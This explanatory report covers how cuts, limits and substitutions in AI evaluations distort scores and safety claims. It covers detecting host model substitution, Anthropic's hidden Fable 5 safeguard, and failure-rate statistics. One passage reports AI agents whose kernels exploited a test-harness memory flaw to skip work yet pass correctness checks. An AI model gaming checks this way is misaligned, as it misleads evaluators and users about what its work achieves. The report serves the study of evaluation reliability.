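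The choice of score changes how Sol compares with Astra, which scored 39.0% on the same test. That is about seven times Sol's score if Sol got 5.5%, and a little over three times if it got 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, but a six-point change here doubles the score. The 11.5% figure is better evidence of how dangerous Sol could be, but 5.5% is fairer for comparing the models at equal budgets if Astra also ran under the 300-turn limit. A reader who copies the number from the results table will probably miss the footnote, which is attached to the text above the table.

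Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that it isn't unusual for scores to shift in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed about the test. Anthropic's changelogs do this for small corrections, and OpenAI's footnote does part of it.

Two other notes on OpenAI's page affect comparisons. The company removed a six-hour time limit when it tested Astra and Sol on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks. It says this made little difference because both models are fast, but it doesn't give the scores with the limit. It also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum is sensible for showing what a model can do, but chance can inflate the result, as it does when reporting the best of five seeds. If five effort levels were equally good and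 their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five would typically be about 2.3 points too high.

### Plans cut off before the end

A trial run can show that a token limit is too low before the limit affects any results. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what helps a model repair code that has failed its tests. One aid was extra computation, which the model used to write a diagnosis and a repair plan before changing anything. Plans were originally limited to 1,024 tokens, but 20% of them were cut off at that limit in a trial run. The researchers doubled the limit to 2,048 and listed the change among their departures from the original design.

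If they had kept the lower limit, a fifth of the plans would have been incomplete, so they might have underestimated the value of planning. The new limit solved most of the problem for short programs, but 5% of those plans still ran out of space, as did 22% of plans for repairs to large software projects.

Lyu and colleagues also tried budgets two and four times as large, and the benefit of planning didn't grow, which suggests that the cut-offs don't explain their finding that planning helped little on large projects. On a set of hard short programs, even a 256-token plan raised the average share of tests passed from 30% to 49%. A truncated plan can evidently still be useful, so a high share of cut-off outputs is a reason to try a larger limit, but only rerunning the test with that limit shows how much the original one lowered performance.

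### Code that looks fast because it skips the work

The program being tested can also skip computation. If a benchmark rewards speed, a program can score well by leaving out part of the calculation, provided that the test harness doesn't detect the omission.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company that made The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of AI agents that wrote kernels (small programs that run on Nvidia's processors). The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside users soon tried the code and found that some of the gains weren't real, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the testing code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers.

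Such a flaw can arise when the harness first runs the standard program, stores the right answer in memory, and then releases that memory without erasing it. When the new kernel allocates memory for its own answer, it receives the same block. It does little or no work and returns the right answer already stored there. The harness records a correct result with a very short running time.

Filling the memory with meaningless values before each run would expose this trick. Running the new kernel before the standard one would also expose it, because there would be no answer to reuse. The harness must also wait for the processor to finish before stopping the clock. Programs usually send work to a graphics processor and continue without waiting, so a timer stopped too early may measure only how long it took to send the request.

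The calculation that exposed the 410-hour training run also works for kernels. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows by the ordinary method takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 at its peak would need roughly 0.14 milliseconds, so a kernel with a reported time of 0.01 milliseconds would be running at about 14 times the processor's limit. Such a kernel either skips necessary work or uses a legitimate shortcut, such as one that works when half of each matrix consists of zeros. The reviewer should therefore test it on fresh random inputs before accusing anyone of cheating.

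### The compute facts that belong beside a score

For a training claim, a report should give the number of parameters, the tokens processed, the type of processor and the processor-hours, with any hours lost to crashes listed separately. Anyone can then repeat the calculation at the start of this section. A test score needs a different set of facts:

| Fact | What a reader can't tell without it |
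|---|---|
| Token budget per task, and which tokens count towards it | Whether long tasks had a fair chance |
| Reasoning effort, and whether the tester chose the best of several levels | Which setting would reproduce the score |
| Limits on time and turns | Whether slowness or many small steps caused failures |
| Attempts per task, and any feedback between them | Whether the score reflects one try or several |
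| Tokens and time actually used | Whether two models with equal scores cost the same to run |
| Number of failures that ended at each limit | How much a larger budget could raise the score |

The last of these is the easiest for testers to leave out, because it comes from the run log rather than the settings. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the limits mattered, even if the rest is correct.

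Most of this fits in a short note under a results table: "The model solved 124 of 200 tasks (62%). It had one attempt per task at high effort, with no feedback, no time or turn limit, and a cap of 10 million tokens per task, including input and reasoning. It used an average of 3.1 million tokens and 50 minutes per task. Of the 76 failed attempts, 31 reached the token cap." A reader can work out from this that a larger token budget might raise the score to as much as 77.5%, and that the cap did not cause the other 45 failures.

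## Checking that the model tested is the model named

A tester can request high reasoning effort and a generous token limit, but if another company hosts the model, that company's systems determine whether the request has any effect. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through Amazon Bedrock, a hosting service, the model did equally well at all three effort settings. The requests had gone through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and the effort setting had never properly reached Amazon. A report listing a score for each effort level would have mislabeled at least two of the three scores.

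A host can deliver less than the named model in other ways too. It can quantize the model, which means storing each weight at lower precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This saves memory and processing time but rounds every weight. The host can also cap replies at fewer tokens than it advertises, return them unfinished, add its own instructions to the prompt, or change the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Or it can answer some requests with a smaller or older model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a host might do this to save money or because the servers for the named model are busy.

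### One model, 15 hosts

Epoch AI measured how much the host affects a model's score by running the same open models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. It kept everything else the same and averaged four runs per host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives results for GLM-4.6 from 15 hosts. The model scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

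A 40-point gap is too large to be chance, since even a single run at 80% has a margin of error under 6 points. But it doesn't prove that anyone served the wrong model, because failed requests counted as wrong answers in this comparison. A perfect copy of a model that scores 80% would score 40% if half of its replies never arrived.

Most of the causes that Epoch AI found across its tests are of this kind:

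- Some hosts, including Mancer, rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time.
- Mancer and AtlasCloud returned empty or cut-off replies that hadn't reached the token limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one.
- A few replies ran past a ten-minute time limit, and a few models repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

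Both of the lowest scorers are on the list for empty or cut-off replies. Fireworks is too, but only for requests sent through OpenRouter. Its score of about 80% came from its own interface, so a report needs to name the route as well as the host. OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap came from quantization, which Epoch AI didn't try to measure.

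Hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI says that new models often have bugs that hosts fix over time, but most people want scores in the first week. The format of the requests can also affect scores. MiniMax, a model developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user, differ by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

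Most of these faults show up in a good run log. The tester can count errors, empty replies and replies cut off before the requested limit, then change hosts if there are many. Dropping the incomplete replies would probably inflate the score, as leaving out timed-out items does.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A complete reply from the wrong weights leaves no error in the log. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a way to detect such changes from the text alone. The test compares many replies from the service with many from a trusted copy, such as the developer's published weights on the tester's own computer:

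1. Choose the prompts, the temperature and the maximum length. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short passages from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the service, or 250 from each.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. If the service returns only text, compare characters instead.
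4. Let *A* be the average count for two replies from the trusted copy, *B* for two from the service, and *C* for one from each. The distance between the services is then *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. Shuffle the 500 replies between the two groups many times, recalculating the distance each time. The *p* value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

If the two sources behave identically, the three averages should be about the same and the distance near zero. Suppose two trusted replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the service match at 16, and one from each match at 11. The distance is 12 + 16 − (2 × 11), or 6. If only three of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the *p* value is 0.003. The service's high average would also be a clue, because it means the service's replies vary less than they should.

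The tester controls false alarms by choosing the *p* value below which to flag a service. At a threshold of 0.05, an audit of 31 honest services would flag one or two of them by chance. Gao and colleagues used 0.01, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged a service only if at least half of the repeats fell below the threshold. They also compared each service with two trusted copies, one at full 32-bit precision and one at 16-bit, since both are common, and a service failed only if it differed from both.

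In simulations with 250 replies from each source, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. The changes included quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text). Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models from Meta, and flagged 11. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

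Together passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed a change likely to affect answers (quantization, in its case). It may not have quantized the models in the audit, or the test may have been too weak to detect quantization. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that the company knew nothing about the research before publication.

### When an honest host fails

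A flag means that the replies differ, which can happen even when the weights are right. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own computers to pick the most likely token at every step, which should remove chance. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. They suspect the cause is small differences in how processors calculate and in each host's software.

Deliberate changes in settings cause larger differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit on known changes. The audit flagged a different model 78% of the time, a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. Flagging the switch in reasoning effort is a false alarm if the tester only wants to know whether the model is the same. But if the tester paid for high effort and got minimal effort, their benchmark score is misleading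 and the flag is useful.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates honest settings. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each reply from the service. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives it. The score for a whole reply is

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

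A higher temperature makes all the replies more surprising, while a substitute model makes some of them stand out. The test therefore finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the replies with *z* above 3. To decide how many of these to allow, the tester repeats the process on replies from the real model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For short replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, a service could have up to seven replies out of 200 with *z* above 3 without being flagged.

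The test's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of configurations. Some hosts apply a penalty that discourages a model from repeating words. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of their list of configurations, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of simulated audits. When they included penalties, no ordinary honest service in the study had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%.

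They then simulated a dishonest host that answers 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. The new test's developers made this comparison, but the older tests' poor results make sense because their thresholds had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

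Both methods need access to the weights or a trusted copy. For closed models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. The test repeatedly asks each service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices can identify it. An audit takes 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced. This test, too, can flag the correct model if its settings have been changed.

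Other audits suggest that the problem is common among resellers. *KBF* (2026) reports a test that detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another in its main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. The test flagged 7 of 28 services in the field. With only 16 comparisons to measure false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%, so some of the seven may have been flagged wrongly.

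### Which changes escape

| Test | Requests to the service | What else the tester needs | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250, an average of ten per prompt | A trusted copy to sample from | 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, and occasional substitution |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 to 400, one per prompt | The model's weights | 4-bit precision, and some older releases of the same model |
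| Miao and colleagues | 250, spread over five questions | A trusted service for the same model | A host that recognises the test questions |

The hardest substitute for Mei and colleagues to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B answered 10% of requests in place of Qwen3.8-27B, their test detected the substitution on short replies 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400. On long replies, the test almost never detected one version of this substitute, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. The test also hardly ever flagged the three hosts that served Qwen3.8-27B at 4-bit precision.

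Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell an original model's answers from those of its 8-bit version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The test by Gao and colleagues lost its power to detect substitution when an 8-bit version answered only 20% of requests. Asking a model what it is doesn't help, because it can rarely report its own size or precision correctly and a host can instruct it to give another name.

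The changes that are hardest to detect often have little effect on an average score. Suppose the named model would score 80% and a substitute 60%. If the substitute answers a random 10% of the questions, the expected score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60, or 78%. The effect of quantization is less predictable. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original, but quantizing the smaller Llama-3 8B lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

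A dishonest host can also recognise a famous benchmark and send only its questions to the real model. The benchmark score is then accurate for the named model but wrong for the service customers use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test by Gao and colleagues doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. Test questions are harder to recognise when they are mixed with ordinary requests.

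Some services return the probability of each token along with the text. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities more revealing than text alone, but the values vary a little with hardware and software, and a host can stop providing them. Their strongest option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. But the host has to agree to use one, and the tester has to trust the company that made the processor.

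### A hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

A model's developer can also limit it, and outsiders may then have no trusted copy to use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards for four kinds of request. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers), and the user received a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about building frontier language models, but with reduced ability and no notice to the user.

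*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, quotes the original system card on this fourth group. The card stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement described only the other three groups. The system card did disclose the restriction, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the model's documentation didn't. Users could therefore know that the policy existed, but they couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

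Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that technical limits would also stop developers who ignore the terms.

That explains the limit but not the secrecy. The essay suggests a plausible reason for hiding it. People trying to defeat a safeguard can try thousands of prompts and keep adjusting the ones that get past it, which is much harder if they can't tell when it has acted. But the essay also notes that Anthropic used visible safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous.

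Critics objected to both the limit and the secrecy. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. The essay's most practical objection is that safeguards sometimes act on harmless requests, and users can't report these mistakes if they never learn of them. Some safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all, because their work resembles frontier model development and they couldn't tell whether it would trigger the limit.

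By 10 June, Anthropic had already dropped the covert policy, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's system card, revised on 11 June, describes a visible safeguard. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose an automatic fallback that is recorded in the response.

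### What a hidden limit does to an outside evaluation

Suppose an outside evaluator tests Fable 5 on 100 language-model engineering tasks. The unrestricted model would solve 70 of them, but a hidden safeguard acts on 40 of the tasks and cuts the success rate on those from 70% to 40%. The evaluator reports a success rate of 58%, and nothing in the log indicates a problem.

With visible refusals, the log would record 40 refusals and 60 answers, 42 of them successful. The evaluator could report a 70% success rate on the answered tasks and a possible range of 42% to 82% on all 100 tasks. With the automatic fallback, the log would record which 40 answers came from Opus.

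The hidden result, 58%, is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer gets, but not of how much the underlying model could speed up AI development, which is often what a safety evaluator wants to know. The error makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

The statistical tests would probably miss a limit like this because their tasks, such as choosing a colour or continuing a Wikipedia article, have nothing to do with building language models. Even if a tester sent 250 requests drawn at random from Fable 5's ordinary traffic, the chance of the safeguard affecting at least one would be about 7% (1 − 0.9997²⁵⁰). A better test would use machine-learning tasks and compare the results with those of an unrestricted copy, but the tester would need Anthropic to supply it.

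People also can't reliably spot the difference from the quality of the answers. One commenter on the essay was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when he received a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. He wrote that the work was good enough that he wouldn't have known without the notice.

Even when safeguards are visible, they can mislead someone who reads only the model's name. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners without some of the safeguards. But Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests in its place. Anthropic states in the card whether each of its results comes from Mythos 5 or Fable 5. An outside evaluator should do the same, ask the developer in writing which safeguards apply to the test account, and save the record of which model answered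 each item. If Fable 5 was tested on language-model development before the change, the evaluator cannot identify the affected answers from such a record and would have to rerun the tests.

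## What a safety or capability claim is worth after a reduction

An evaluator who can't rerun the affected tests on Claude Fable 5 must decide what the existing score supports. That depends on the claim being made and on whether the reduction raised or lowered the score. If a hidden limit held the model to 58%, the score is good evidence that the model can do many of the tasks, but poor evidence that it can't do the rest.

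### Which way each cut pushes a result

| Cut | Usual error | Example of a claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard items dropped | Overstates ability | "The model solves 72% of the benchmark" |
| Items dropped at random | Right on average, but less precise | "Model A is 3 points better than model B" |
| Failed runs or unlucky seeds left out | Overstates typical performance | "The new method works better" |
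| Fewer attempts per task | Understates danger | "The model can't carry out this attack" |
| Lower limit on tokens, time or turns | Understates ability, mostly on long tasks | "The model is below the danger threshold" |
| Fewer tests for harmful behaviour | Hides rare failures | "We saw no harmful answers" |
| Less training data | Often understates what the full dataset would achieve | "This safety training has little effect" |
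| A weaker model or a safeguard handles some requests | Understates the named model's ability | "The model can't speed up AI research" |

These are tendencies, and a single cut can mislead two readers in opposite ways. In the earlier example where 100 hard items timed out, the model's score rose from 62% to 72.5%, so a customer comparing models would overrate it. But its successes on hard items fell from 40 to 20, so a safety reviewer who cares only about the hardest tasks would underrate its capability.

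Making a test easier can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its model o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI didn't hide its choice, since it stated which version it had used and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a reader could have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous than o1.

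Safeguards can have the same effect. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when safeguards were off, and about the same when they were on. Someone who saw only the results with safeguards would miss the improvement.

### Why a dangerous result survives a cut

A tester needs only one genuine example to show that a model can do something, and that example still counts if other cases are removed from the test. Showing that the model can't do it requires ruling out every realistic combination of prompt, tools, token budget and number of attempts. The model might have succeeded in any case that was removed, so each removal weakens a finding of "no success".

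Suppose a tester plans 250 attempts at a set of simulated attacks but runs only 25. One success among the 25 shows that the model can carry out that attack, whatever would have happened in the other 225. But if all 25 fail, the tester has little basis for saying that the model is harmless, because some of the other 225 might have succeeded.

The argument applies to claims about what is possible, but not to claims about how often it happens. If a developer reports one successful attack and omits 99 failures, the success is still real, but readers may think that the model usually succeeds. The omission matters less if an attacker can easily retry than if defenders would catch the attacker after the first failure.

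A negative result can still be strong evidence if the test was easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work and on which science students score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. This reasoning assumes that the model had a fair chance. If it failed because it refused to answer or ran out of tokens, its low score doesn't show that it lacks the skill, even on an easy test.

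### False positives and faulty scoring

Some successes are not genuine. The model may have cheated or seen the solution in training, or the scoring software may have passed a wrong answer. Suppose the software wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. A model that can't do any of the tasks would then average two false successes in 200 attempts, with an 87% chance of at least one. An unexamined success in a large test is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous ability.

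The asymmetry holds despite this objection because a success is much easier to check than a negative result. People can read the transcript of a success, look for shortcuts, and run the attack again on a fresh system. To check a negative result, a reviewer would have to look for scoring errors in every failed attempt, and would still learn nothing about the attempts that never took place.

Reviewers should also check some of the failures. If they check only the successes, they can only lower the number of successes, which makes the model look safer. McCaslin and colleagues note that a marking scheme can be too rigid, for example if it rejects a correct answer given in different units.

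Tests of harmful behaviour have a related problem, because the scorer is often another language model. In joint tests reported by AISI, such judges disagreed with human annotators on the safety of agents' actions about 23% of the time with one model and 28% with another. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the annotators. These figures count every disagreement, so they don't measure the share of unsafe actions that the judges missed.

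*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. But if harmful answers are rare, a random sample of 100 may contain none, so it can't show how many the automated judge misses. The tester can add known harmful answers and count how many the judge catches.

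### What no failures in 1,000 trials means

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it handles all of them safely. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful answer in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time.

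| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a true 1% rate produces no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

If the developer planned 1,000 trials, ran 100 and reported only "no harmful answers", a reader who knew the plan would assume an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, but the 100 trials can't rule out a rate as high as 3%. Over a million similar requests, this raises the upper bound from about 3,000 harmful answers to about 30,000.

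The bound also fails if someone chose which trials to report. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1% and a team tests it in ten separate batches of 100. The chance that at least one batch has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.37)^10, or about 99%. If the team published only that batch, the formula would wrongly give a bound of 3%, however often the model failed in the other nine.

When the scorer misses some failures, the upper bound on the failure rate has to rise. If a judge catches 75% of harmful answers and flags none in 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.4%, compared with 0.3% for a judge that catches them all. If the judge catches only 30%, the bound is 1%.

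### When the trials aren't independent

A tester might get 1,000 trials by sending 100 requests ten times each. Whether this is as good as sending 1,000 different requests depends on why the model fails.

Suppose 1% of all possible requests always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. Repeating a request is then useless, because the result will be the same each time. A test with 100 different requests misses the problem 37% of the time, even if it collects ten answers to each, while a test with 1,000 different requests misses it only 0.004% of the time. If the smaller test finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the share of bad requests is therefore 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 different requests would give.

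If every request instead has the same 1% chance of a harmful answer each time, repeats are as good as new requests. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of answers per request and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same request. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 trials are worth about 357 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.8%.

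Different requests can also be near copies of each other. If a program made 1,000 requests by putting different names into 20 templates, the test may cover only 20 kinds of request. So a report needs to give the number of different requests and explain how the tester made them.

Even with full independence, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers keep rewording a request until one version works and then share it, so their success rate can be far above 0.3%.

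### Three successes in ten attempts

An evaluation's conclusion can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, and that it did so in three of ten attempts.

If the true success rate is 30%, a single attempt has a 70% chance of failing. The chance that every attempt fails drops to 34% (0.7³) with three independent attempts and 3% (0.7¹⁰) with ten. A tester who ran only one attempt to save money would probably have reported that the model couldn't finish the attack.

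Three successes in ten are not enough to establish that the true rate is 30%, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and the risk of missing the ability varies greatly within it:

| True success rate | One attempt misses it | Three attempts miss it | Ten attempts miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 93% | 80% | 48% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 65% | 35% | 4% | Under 0.01% |

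At the low end, a tester who made ten attempts would still miss the ability about half the time, and would need 42 attempts to bring that risk below 5%. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, so testers are strongly tempted to run fewer.

The number of attempts also affects the comparison with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts with the full budget, as Mythos Preview did, but four other models had only five. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all five attempts 17% of the time. AISI disclosed these numbers, so readers can see that the evidence against those four models is weaker.

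AISI also counted the steps completed in each attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. With few attempts, the step count is more informative than the number of complete successes, because an attempt that fails at step 30 still shows that the model came close.

Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck on ordinary computer systems earlier in the simulation. If the model had ten attempts at this attack too, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

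In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. This doesn't prove that the April version could have finished Cooling Tower, because the model had changed. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could also be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their combined average, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

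The successes also have limits, because both simulated networks lacked active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The counts behind a safety table

System cards often report safety as a percentage. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers harmful requests in single messages, harmless requests that the model should answer, and longer conversations. It states that, unless otherwise specified, the tests used the final model with safeguards on. Readers therefore know which model the results describe, but they also need several counts to interpret a percentage.

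Suppose a table in a system card lists "100% safe responses" to harmful requests. These invented cases show how much the counts matter:

| What else the card discloses | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No bound on the failure rate |
| 500 responses, each to a different request | The failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.6% |
| 500 responses, ten to each of 50 requests | If failures depend entirely on the request, fewer than about 6% of similar requests cause them |
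| 460 safe responses and 40 missing ones, from 500 planned | Between 0% and 8% of the planned responses could have been harmful |

The bounds in the second and third rows are statistical and apply to requests beyond the test. The bound in the last row applies only to the 500 planned responses and holds whatever the 40 missing ones would have been. If those 40 were lost at random, the 460 safe responses would put the failure rate on similar requests below about 0.7%. But if the software stopped whenever an answer became too long, the missing answers might include the most detailed instructions for causing harm.

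Rounding can hide failures too. If the developer rounds to the nearest whole percentage, "100%" could mean 498 safe responses out of 500. With two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.3%, more than twice the bound with no failures. Publishing the count, "498 of 500", would avoid the problem.

### What to do once a cut comes to light

The best response is usually to run the missing part of the test, as long as the same model version and settings are still available. If a developer found no failures in the first 100 of 1,000 planned trials, it should run the other 900 and report all 1,000 together. It shouldn't stop early or drop any trials because of how the results look. If the provider has since replaced the model, the developer needs to rerun the whole test, and the new result applies only to the new version.

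A rerun may be unnecessary if the conclusion would hold even if the model had answered every skipped question correctly. Suppose a developer decided in advance that a score below 60% on 100 questions would rule out a dangerous ability, but the software ran only 80. If the model answered 36 correctly, its score on all 100 must be between 36% and 56%, so the ability is still ruled out. If it answered 44 correctly, its published score would be 55%, which is also below the threshold. But its full score could be anywhere from 44% to 64%, so the developer can't rule out the ability without running the other 20 questions.

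When neither approach settles the matter, the developer can make a narrower claim. "The model can't finish this attack" might become "The model failed three attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens each". The narrower claim is accurate but may no longer justify releasing the model, in which case the developer would need other evidence or stronger safeguards. Another option is to publish the result under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

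The developer should withdraw a claim if nobody can establish what was missing, or if someone chose the reported runs for their results and the other runs no longer exist. For example, if someone picks a batch of 100 safe answers from ten batches and the other nine are lost, the 100 answers are real but put no useful limit on how often the model fails. The model may still be safe, but this test gives no reason to think so.

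A cut to testing needs only a correction if the worst-case result is still well below the danger threshold. Cuts are more expensive to handle when the missing results could change the decision, because the company should then delay the decision or keep the precautions it would use for a dangerous model until it knows more. A company could fairly object that testing would become too expensive if reviewers treated every incomplete test as a warning without considering how much was missing.

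### What developers have to disclose

STREAM has 28 criteria, and several of them would expose a hidden reduction. For full credit, a developer has to report:

- the number of items tested and, for a shortened test, the original number and how the developer chose the subset;
- the model version and the safeguards in force;
- the limits on resources such as tokens and time;
- a suitable summary of the scores, such as the mean or maximum, with the uncertainty and the number of runs;
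- which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer set these thresholds before the test.

All of this must appear in the same report, so a developer gets no credit for a number that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Details that would help someone build a weapon are an exception. The developer can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

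STREAM is voluntary, and its current version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It requires developers to state how many runs they included in the published statistics, but not how many they started. A company that did ten runs and reported the best five could write "five" and meet that criterion. An expected-run list would reveal the five missing runs.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but the developers wrote them before STREAM was available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly for some test in at least one report, but the other seven were met in none. No report gave full details of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or stated what result would prove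 their conclusions wrong. Quality also varied within OpenAI's report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another.

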